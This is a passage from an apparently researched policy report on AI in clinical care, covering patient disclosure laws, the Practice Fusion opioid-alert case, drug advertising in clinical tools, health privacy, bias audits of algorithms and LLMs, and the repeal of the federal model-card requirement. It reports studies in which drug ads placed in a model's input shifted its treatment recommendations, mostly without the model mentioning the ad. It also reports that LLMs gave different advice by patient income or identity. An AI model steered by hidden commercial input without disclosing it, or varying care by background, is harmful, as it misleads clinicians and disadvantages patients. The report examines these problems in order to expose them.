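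The woman with the missed clot would have a better chance against the developer in Europe, but she could still lose. The court would ask whether the tool was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a tool with a disclosed miss rate of one clot in 20 might meet that standard. Doctors and hospitals provide services, so their own mistakes remain under national negligence law, which varies by country. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

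## Disclosure, consent and loyalty to the patient

Malpractice law compensates patients after an injury, but doctors also have duties that apply even when nothing goes wrong. They must give patients the information they need to agree to treatment, maintain confidentiality and put patients' interests first. A program can't owe anyone loyalty, so in AI-assisted care the company that sells the tool or the people who use it must take on these duties.

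### What consent law already requires

Before treating a patient, a doctor must explain the benefits, risks and alternatives. American courts use two tests to decide how detailed this explanation must be, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Some states require what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others require what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under the first test, a doctor has little duty to mention AI until other doctors start doing so. Under the second, the duty depends on how much patients care about the use of AI.

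Few courts have ruled on whether doctors must tell patients when they use AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke explains that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though there are exceptions. Consent law mainly covers what a doctor does to the patient. Surgeons, for example, don't usually tell patients which textbooks and colleagues they consulted before an operation.

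### Matching disclosure to risk and choice

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and two colleagues proposed a middle course in *JAMA* in 2025. They note that doctors rarely tell patients about older decision support, such as automatic readers of heart tracings. AI may be different because patients feel differently about it. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives the survey results they rely on: 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care.

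But telling patients about every tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust, according to a summary of the article in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Mello and colleagues would have a hospital ask two questions about each tool, which also appear in slides for Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*:

1. How great is the risk of physical harm, given how likely errors are to reach the patient and how serious they would be?
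2. Can the patient do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or taking extra care?

Whether a hospital asks for permission to use an AI tool, tells the patient about it, or does neither depends on the tool's risk and on what the patient can do with the information. A patient can refuse to let an AI scribe record a visit, so the doctor should ask. A patient who knows that AI wrote a message about a drug dose can call the clinic if the dose looks wrong, so the hospital should disclose it. A sepsis alarm carries a higher risk than either, but a feverish patient can't opt out or watch for a missing alert, so by this logic there is little reason to mention the alarm at the bedside.

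When a hospital does disclose a tool, Mello wants it to tell patients that the tool exists, what it is for, the basics of how it works, what the clinician's role is, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choice they have. A hospital that has never tested the tool locally would struggle to describe its monitoring.

One weakness of the second question is that the hospital largely controls the answer. A hospital that offers no way to opt out also has less reason to tell patients about the tool. Mello and colleagues partly address this by asking hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to give patients a role in governing it. The first question also covers only physical harm, so it could miss a tool that leaks private information or favors longer life over comfort.

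### Whether to tell patients more, or less

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, think patients should be able to find out about every tool. They propose three levels:

| Level | What happens | Which tools |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A written notice, for instance on a website | Low-risk tools, which they think are the majority |
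| Assent | The patient hears about the tool and agrees | Medium-risk tools that a patient can safely refuse, such as AI scribes |
| Informed consent | The doctor discusses risks, benefits and alternatives | High-risk tools, and medium-risk ones where refusing adds risk |

Stein and colleagues reject the argument that using AI is like asking a colleague, which doctors don't normally disclose. AI tools are harder to explain, and many lack consistent proof of benefit. They also usually prompt the doctor to act when the doctor hasn't asked for advice. Stein and colleagues would still let a doctor overrule a tool without telling the patient, because patients expect the doctor to have the final word. That seems too lenient if the tool had found a possible brain bleed, since the patient might want a second opinion.

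Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that consent may be invalid in some circumstances if the doctor leaves out certain risks. These include cyberattacks, systematic bias and a mismatch between the software's assumptions and the patient's situation. The mismatch matters most in practice, because the patient may be the only person who can notice it.

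The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues instead that clinicians have no ethical obligation to tell patients they use machine learning tools. He rejects four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy, and whether the information is material to the patient's decision. He also warns that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping those responsible avoid blame when someone misuses a system.

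Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London share that worry but conclude instead that hospitals must first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then decide which uses need consent. Their Bioethics Today essay, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, points out that patients already sign long forms at the front desk, which they rarely read and cannot negotiate. Adding a sentence about AI to such a form would protect the hospital more than the patient.

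Surveys show clearer support for disclosure than for a right to refuse. Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at a New Jersey health network. On a five-point scale, they agreed that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on an opt-out (3.33). They strongly rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38). Almost all were white and 81% had a college degree, so other patients may answer differently.

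In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of 42 participants thought it was important to be told about every use of AI in their care, but in focus groups some didn't mind not being told about minor uses such as scheduling. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools are nobody else's business. Another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

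The best policy is probably for hospitals to publish a list of every AI tool they use, and for clinicians to discuss a tool with a patient only when the patient has a real decision to make. The list costs little, and journalists and patient groups will read it even if most patients don't.

### Disclosure laws in California, Texas and Europe

California and Texas have taken different approaches. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI writes or speaks (text in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Each message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). An email needs the disclaimer at the top, while a chat must display it throughout, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024).

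The largest exception to California's disclaimer law is for messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) adds that the law doesn't cover scheduling or billing, and that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break it. Under the exception for reviewed messages, a nurse can approve an AI draft after a quick look and send it without a notice. The exception relies on reviewers to catch mistakes, but experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they will.

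Since September 2025, Texas's SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has also required providers to tell patients about AI used in relation to their care. Neither law exempts AI advice that a clinician has reviewed.

| Law | Who must inform the patient | About what | When | Main exception |
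|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | AI-generated messages about clinical information | In the message | Messages a licensed provider has reviewed |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner | AI used for diagnosis | No set time | None for reviewed advice |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | The provider | AI used in relation to care | By the first day of treatment | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
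| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The developer, through the product's design | Direct interaction with AI | During the interaction | When it is obvious |

Providers must disclose a sepsis alarm in Texas but not under California's law. Texas covers more tools, but a provider can comply on the first day with a line in the admission papers. In California, by contrast, patients learn about the AI while they can still question the message. Italy's rule is the broadest. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, it requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care.

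California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, also prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed person is providing the care. A chatbot called "Dr. Lee, MD" would probably violate it. Professional boards can enforce the law against companies, so posing as a licensed professional is one of the few complaints about a chatbot that a California board could pursue. The law does not cover bad advice from a chatbot that is clearly identified as software.

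### The right to ask for a person

American patients have no general right to have a person reconsider a decision made with AI, even if they are given a phone number to reach one. Some narrower rules come close. California's SB 1120, for example, requires a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. In Utah's program for AI prescription renewals, patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

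Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or explicit consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a clinical score that staff almost always follow might count, even though a doctor formally decides.

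Refusing AI altogether is a bigger demand than asking for a review. A participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether a surgeon should also let the patient choose the sutures. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over their bodies and their information, but weaker ones over the aids a doctor uses to think. An objection is therefore more persuasive if it concerns data going to an outside company or a model untested on similar patients.

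Stein and colleagues would respect a refusal even when it increases the patient's risk, since patients may refuse other care on the same terms. Their example is a patient who declines a chatbot proven to make therapy for depression more effective. The hospital would then have to explain what the patient was giving up.

Human review gives patients someone to tell about a fact the software missed, though it won't always improve the decision, because clinicians sometimes overturn correct advice. The right to human review matters most when an AI agent works alone, and in that case it needs a time limit. At a rural clinic without a doctor, a right to review in six weeks would do little for a patient whose medicine runs out on Friday.

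### Loyalty and the Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco electronic health records company, shows what can happen when a tool serves someone other than the patient. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It had promoted the deal as a good return on investment, and the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The Justice Department did not name the opioid maker, but Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty later that year to paying a health records company to recommend its opioids.

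The civil case covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, and in some cases write the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion did not admit these wider allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Of the $145 million, $25.4 million was a criminal fine, about 25 times the opioid payment, and nearly $1 million was a forfeiture. The remaining $118.6 million settled the civil claims, some of which were unrelated to drug companies, such as the claim that Practice Fusion had lied to get its software certified. Under the deal, Practice Fusion could still use sponsored alerts if an independent body approved each one first.

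A doctor could not have spotted the problem by checking the alert's sources. Every citation may be accurate even when a sponsor has picked the guideline and decided which patients it applies to. This is another weakness in the Cures Act exemption, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. With an LLM, a sponsor could get a similar effect by adding one line to the model's instructions. That line could influence thousands of differently worded answers, leaving no single alert to inspect.

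The criminal charges relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payments meant to generate business that federal health programs pay for. Prosecutors must prove that the company acted knowingly and willfully, which is easier when it has boasted about the sponsor's profits. Patients have no simple way to check for such payments. The federal website Open Payments lists what drug companies give individual doctors, including meals, but not what they pay software companies.

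### Advertising in tools for doctors

OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions, is free because advertisers pay for it. More than half of American physicians use it regularly, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. They asked it 30 million questions in May 2026. Some see an ad, often from a drug company, during the roughly five-second wait for an answer. OpenEvidence says ads appear on 5% of questions, which would be 1.5 million that month.

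OpenEvidence's ads are short videos matched to what the doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The article reports $100 million in revenue for 2025 and 18 million consultations that December. If every month had been as busy as December, and ads had appeared on 5% of consultations and provided all the revenue, each consultation with an ad would have earned roughly $9. An ordinary web ad earns a few cents at most. Drug companies evidently place a high value on reaching a doctor who is about to choose a treatment.

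OpenEvidence promises a "distinct separation" between advertising and its generated answers, though its policy lets the company change the rules at any time. An ad shown before an answer is much less dangerous than an alert that a drug company helped write, but it can still influence the doctor.

Drug ads in a model's input can also influence its treatment recommendations. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a labeled drug ad just before the case. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the ads raised the advertised drug's share of recommendations from 35% to 47.6%. The models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers.

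*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary, reports that the effect varied by company. It was more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models tested showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to being chosen every time.

The ads mostly moved the models between acceptable treatments and did not clearly make them recommend bad ones. That is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence hard to detect, because a doctor reviewing one answer would find nothing wrong with it. To detect it, someone has to run the same cases with and without the ad and compare the totals. The researchers recommend that developers and health systems do this.

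The researchers put the ad into the model's input, whereas OpenEvidence shows it to the doctor, so the study doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers are biased. The study is more relevant to consumer chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it intended to put ads in ChatGPT, so the design question is whether the model can read them.

### Proposed limits on commercial steering

*AI-Powered CDS in Medicine* summarizes the rules that Nina Singh and Mello have proposed for ads in clinical decision support. They want labels on ads, a clear separation between ads and clinical answers, strict limits on targeting ads by the doctor's question, and continuing oversight by health systems and professional bodies. They acknowledge that advertising lets clinicians use these tools when their employers don't pay for a subscription.

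Medical journals already have a similar rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises them not to sell ads meant to run beside articles about the same product, according to EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* EBSCO tells doctors to avoid any tool that carries drug ads. It sells a competing product, so its advice is also marketing, but the comparison with journals is still a good one.

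Tools can stay in business without drug ads. UpToDate, an older reference service, does not accept them, while OpenEvidence and Doximity do, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. A complete ban on drug ads would be the simplest rule to enforce, but small practices might lose a tool they rely on. Banning only the matching of ads to clinical questions would end the most worrying use of ads and still let companies sell less valuable ad space. Paid influence over answers or alerts should be illegal even without proof of a corrupt motive, because no patient benefits from it.

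Hospitals and insurers, like drug companies, have an interest in what the tool recommends. They could instruct a model to favor cheaper treatments, and a rule limited to advertising wouldn't cover this. Considering cost isn't always wrong, but the doctor and patient should know when the tool has done so.

### Confidentiality and health privacy law

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information only when it is held by insurers, most doctors and hospitals, or companies that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. A hospital may share a patient's record for treatment, payment or its own operations without asking the patient. It can therefore send records to an AI company if the company signs a contract limiting how it uses them.

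HIPAA stops applying to patient data once the data no longer identify anyone. One way to de-identify the data is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates. If a hospital's contract lets the AI company do this, the company can then sell the data or use them to train new models. Hospitals that object need to forbid this in the contract.

Doctors who use a tool without their employer's knowledge may have no such contract. OpenEvidence tells them not to enter identifying information, but identifiers are easy to miss. A question about "a 93-year-old from Springfield admitted on May 4" contains three of HIPAA's identifiers: an age over 89, a town and a date.

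Formal agreements with hospitals are one solution. Mount Sinai put a link to OpenEvidence in its record system without giving the company access to patient data. On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence offered hospitals nationwide free integration with their electronic health records, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The offer includes business associate agreements, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). HIPAA generally requires a patient's permission to use identifiable information for marketing, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing an ad because a doctor asked about blood thinners. Hospitals should settle in the contract whether their doctors will see such ads.

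Consumer tools usually fall outside HIPAA. When a patient copies a blood test result from the hospital's website into a general chatbot, the law no longer protects that copy, because the chatbot company isn't working for the hospital. The patient has to rely on the company's privacy policy, the Federal Trade Commission and state law. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google.

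California holds some consumer software to the same confidentiality standard as doctors. Its medical privacy law covers businesses whose products are "designed to maintain medical information", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The law might not cover a general chatbot because its maker designed it for general use, which can also exempt it from device regulation. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects consumer health data whatever the product's purpose, and it lets people sue companies that misuse the data.

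## Bias, access and safeguards for equitable use

A tool can serve some groups of patients worse than others even if the company selling it keeps every patient's data confidential. This can happen even if the developer didn't intend it and the software has no information about patients' race.

### How predicting costs disadvantaged Black patients

Many health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. There are seldom enough places for everyone, so an algorithm helps choose who gets one. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. If equal scores had meant equal sickness, the share of Black patients among those getting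 extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from what the developer chose to predict:

1. The program was meant for patients with the greatest medical needs, but health records contain no direct measure of need.
2. The developer predicted future health care costs instead, since sick people usually cost more and health systems keep good records of spending.
3. Black patients had less access to care, so less money went to them than to equally sick White patients.
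4. The algorithm learned this pattern and predicted lower costs for Black patients.
5. The program gave priority to patients with the highest predicted costs, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get a place.

Suppose the program accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 a year. Patients in one group get all the care they need, while patients in another get only 70% of it. Someone in the first group qualifies with $8,000 worth of medical need, but someone in the second must have about $11,400 worth ($8,000/0.7), which is 43% more.

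The predictions in this example could all match the hospital's later bills, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem, even if the hospital repeated the test every year. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* therefore checks whether what a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes.

Removing race from the data would not help either, because spending already differs by race. Removing race can help when a formula explicitly adjusts for it, as the old kidney equation did. Lung tests were also adjusted for race, which left many Black patients with undiagnosed disease. In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting these tests, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*.

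The remedy for the cost algorithm was to predict something closer to illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. It also notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical center, so 46.5% is not a national estimate.

### Other ways a tool can become biased

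A model can also do badly for people missing from its training data. *Toward equitable digital health* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm trained mainly in large urban hospitals, which may perform poorly for rural patients or in primary care. This is a particular problem for the argument that these tools improve access to care, since the places with the fewest doctors also supply the least data.

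The predictors can also mislead. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These are irrelevant to stroke but are signs that a person often sees a doctor, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do.

Older scores that do not use machine learning can have similar faults. In interviews and comments collected for *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), one academic organization cited the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. It said several studies had found errors in the score's predictions of death for Black and White patients, and that these errors would probably leave Black patients with fewer resources. The danger is greatest when intensive care is scarce and hospitals give priority to patients they expect to survive.

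### Changing the patient's identity in cases given to LLMs

An LLM has no single target that an auditor can inspect, but researchers can test it for bias by giving it the same case many times and changing only the description of the patient.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest of these tests, by Omar and colleagues. They gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds and put them to nine LLMs, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed their advice even though the clinical details were identical. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of the patient's background, without a medical reason.

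Some differences in recommendations are justified, and others may harm the group that receives more care. A doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about shelter before discharge, for example, while an unnecessary CT scan exposes a rich patient to radiation without any benefit. To know which group got the wrong advice, researchers need physicians to judge what care the case required. Still, it is hard to think of a medical reason for income to determine who needs a scan in an emergency. Real medical records seldom state that a patient is poor, although an LLM might infer it from an address or type of insurance.

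The team later tested GPT-5 on 500 cases, with the same number of identities and an unlabeled version for comparison. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. It also rated several marginalized groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. OpenAI has since released newer models, but hospitals should not assume that more capable models are fairer.

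The problem extends beyond American models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three popular Chinese LLMs and found bias by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less often by education. Qwen, for instance, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and assessed women as needing less pain medication. Researchers have also adapted the method to specific areas of medicine, including gastroenterology (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) and dizziness (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026).

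Telling the model to be fair seems to be only a partial remedy. Bhansali (2025) tested whether simple prompts could reduce socioeconomic bias and found that disparities remained and the effect varied by model. A hospital that adds such an instruction should therefore rerun the test on its own product.

### Whether AI would widen access or create second-class care

Equitable use depends on access as well as fair advice. Supporters of autonomous AI, such as Bergman and colleagues, argue that it could treat patients in places that cannot attract a doctor. Critics fear that poor patients will be left with AI while rich patients keep seeing human clinicians. Wachter calls AI-only care "economy class", which suggests that even some supporters of licensing expect two tiers of care.

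The evidence that AI helps people with little access to care is mostly indirect. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI, but they made every decision themselves. LLMs did better than doing nothing in Wu's written cases, but Bean's volunteers chose the right action no more often with a chatbot than without one. Supporters of the access argument still need a trial that offers an AI agent to some people without a doctor but not to others, and compares the two groups' health a year later.

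Evidence for the critics' fear is also thin, and the pattern in hospitals so far is nearly the opposite. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use it. Independent hospitals were 24 points less likely than members of hospital systems to use predictive AI, and 16 points less likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI but about as likely as others to use generative AI.

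These figures mainly describe software that helps staff. The most common use was writing up notes from a recorded visit, at 73% of hospitals, while 32% had a chatbot for patients. Poorer patients could both go to hospitals where doctors have fewer tools and rely on a chatbot at home because they cannot get an appointment. To find out whether machine care for the poor is becoming common, someone would have to record how many patients are treated without a clinician, by income and place. Utah could start by collecting this data from Doctronic.

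An AI clinic intended as a stopgap could also become permanent, because a state that counts it as meeting a town's need for a doctor has less reason to pay for a human one. Lawmakers could guard against this by continuing to classify the town as short of clinicians, so that it keeps any recruitment money, and by requiring the company to arrange an appointment with a human clinician within a fixed time. One provision of the Cicero bill instead allows greater reliance on AI, by letting a new company exceed its normal caps to treat patients in high-need groups.

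### Which hospitals test their tools

Fewer than half of hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for bias, according to a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues based on a 2023 national survey. About six in ten had checked the models' accuracy on local patients. Hospitals with high profit margins, members of larger systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do these checks.

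The answers probably overstate how common testing is, because a hospital could truthfully say yes after testing only some of its models. A later version of the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI it had tested for accuracy, for bias and after installation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its tools. Even this does not show how good the tests were, since a hospital might compare men with women but never look at patients who speak little English.

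Much of the difference between hospitals comes from staffing. Richwine and colleagues found that members of hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to develop predictive AI themselves, so they probably have more people who can test it. Hospitals using AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the survey's list. If testing each use took 100 hours, testing all of them would take about 940 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. A large system can share that work among many hospitals, while a small independent hospital must do all of it.

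### The rule against discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies it to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule covers software and tools as simple as a paper triage flowchart, if they influence clinical decisions. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use one of the protected traits as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply with these duties.

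The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the rule on decision tools among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the regulation stands.

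It is less clear how vigorously anyone will enforce it. As the deadline approached, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the department had changed its priorities, reorganized and taken down several online guides to compliance.

The rule also covers the known cases of bias poorly. Income is not a protected trait, so a model that orders fewer scans for poor patients breaks the rule only if the result also amounts to discrimination on a listed ground, such as race. After the court's decision, the department says it "cannot and will not" enforce the gender-identity provisions, which leaves transgender patients with less federal protection against a model that treats their identity as a sign of mental illness. The general ban on discrimination could apply to the cost algorithm, but the duty to search for risky tools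 covers only those that use a protected trait as an input, so a hospital could find no mention of race in the algorithm's inputs and conclude that it had nothing to fix.

These duties fall on hospitals and other providers that take federal money. They often do not cover the company that designed the tool, although only that company knows exactly how the model works.

### The end of the federal disclosure requirement

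Until now, another federal rule has helped hospitals get that information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

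ONC abolished both requirements in its HTI-5 rule, released on October 26, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal. The final rule removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still eliminated the model cards.

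According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association, which represents companies that sell electronic health record software, welcomed many of the changes in HTI-5. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of about $108 million a year forever, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. That estimate covers the whole rule, so the model cards account for only part of it.

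Most people who commented on the proposal to remove the cards opposed it. ONC is probably right that few doctors read the cards during a visit, but some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The old criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) supports this, because it calls for "a limited set of identified users" to choose which tools to activate, and those users most need the card.

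The third reason is the weakest. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the remaining safeguard. A hospital needs to know what goes into a model to comply with that rule, but ONC has just stopped requiring developers to disclose it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their contracts and again with every update. A system with forty hospitals can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have to accept the contract it is offered.

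### Reporting results for each group of patients

The most basic safeguard is to publish a tool's results separately for different groups of patients. Researchers already have minimum reporting guidelines for prediction models, TRIPOD+AI, which *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) describes as a 2024 update of an earlier version. But these guidelines are for published papers, so hospitals cannot rely on them to learn what is happening on their own wards.

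Someone also has to decide which results should be equal across groups. A hypothetical sepsis alarm serves two groups of 900 patients, and sepsis is twice as common in group A as in group B. In both groups, half of the patients it flags have sepsis, as do 5% of those it doesn't flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 90 |
| Patients flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 150 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
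| Share of sepsis cases caught | 83% | 56% |
| Share of patients without sepsis who are flagged | 21% | 6% |

The alarm's alerts are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but it misses almost half of the cases in group B. A developer and a patient in group B could therefore disagree about whether it is fair. The hospital could catch more cases in group B by lowering the threshold there, but a smaller share of that group's alerts would then be correct. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalize all these measures at once. A report on the tool should therefore give several of them and explain which one the hospital chose to equalize and why. For a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up check, the share of cases caught matters most.

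Small samples are a bigger obstacle. A hospital needs about 290 sepsis cases in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 70% in the share the tool catches, by the formula used earlier for supervised pilots. If it has nine cases a month and a minority group accounts for a tenth of them, collecting 290 from that group would take 27 years. Twenty such hospitals could collect them in about 16 months by pooling their cases. Hospitals should report their raw counts to a common body, even when those counts are too small to interpret on their own.

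None of this would have exposed the cost algorithm's bias if hospitals had reported only how well it predicted costs. The reports have to compare the health of different groups, for example by counting uncontrolled blood pressure or emergency admissions among the patients in each group whom the tool passed over.

### Help for hospitals that cannot test, and a public register

A rule requiring every hospital to test every tool would be hardest on the hospitals with the least money. They might run a superficial test to comply, or give up tools that help their patients. A state or federal program could instead pay a university or a larger health system to test tools for a group of small hospitals, using each hospital's own data.

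A public register could save some of that work. The FDA's list shows which devices the agency has authorized, but not where hospitals use them or how well they work there. It also leaves out most tools that are not regulated as devices. The old model cards went only to users of the software. A register could combine the 31 facts from the cards with test results from each hospital, broken down by version and patient group. A small hospital could then look for results from similar hospitals before buying.

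Developers would object that this reveals trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern about a model's code but much less so about its error rate. A register could also mislead buyers, who may blame the tool when a hospital reports poor results because its patients are sicker. Hospitals may be reluctant to publish figures that lawyers could use against them, but publishing results under their type and size instead of their name would help.

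### Patients on the committees that choose tools

*AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (2025) reports that the cost algorithm has reached more than 70 million Americans and argues that communities should help shape such tools. Patients can contribute knowledge that technical staff may lack. For example, someone who has skipped appointments because of the bus fare could have told the developer that low spending does not mean good health.

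Patients need to be involved when the hospital decides what to predict, because little can be changed once a finished product arrives. One patient on a committee of specialists may also have little influence. The Cicero bill, for example, gives the public only one of the nine seats on its advisory board. The patient advisers in Stein's survey were nearly all white and mostly college graduates, so a hospital that relied on a similar group would miss many of the people a biased tool is likely to harm. To reach them, the hospital could pay patients for their time and recruit through clinics that serve low-income people.

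### Tying payment to standards

Public insurers have more influence over hospitals than any committee because they pay the bills. Medicare could cover certain AI tools only if the developer reported results by patient group, or it could pay hospitals extra to test them. Large federal incentives similarly helped spread electronic records in hospitals between 2011 and 2014. Generative AI has spread faster than those records did, according to Richwine and colleagues, so there is little need to subsidize its purchase, and the money would do more good if it paid for testing.

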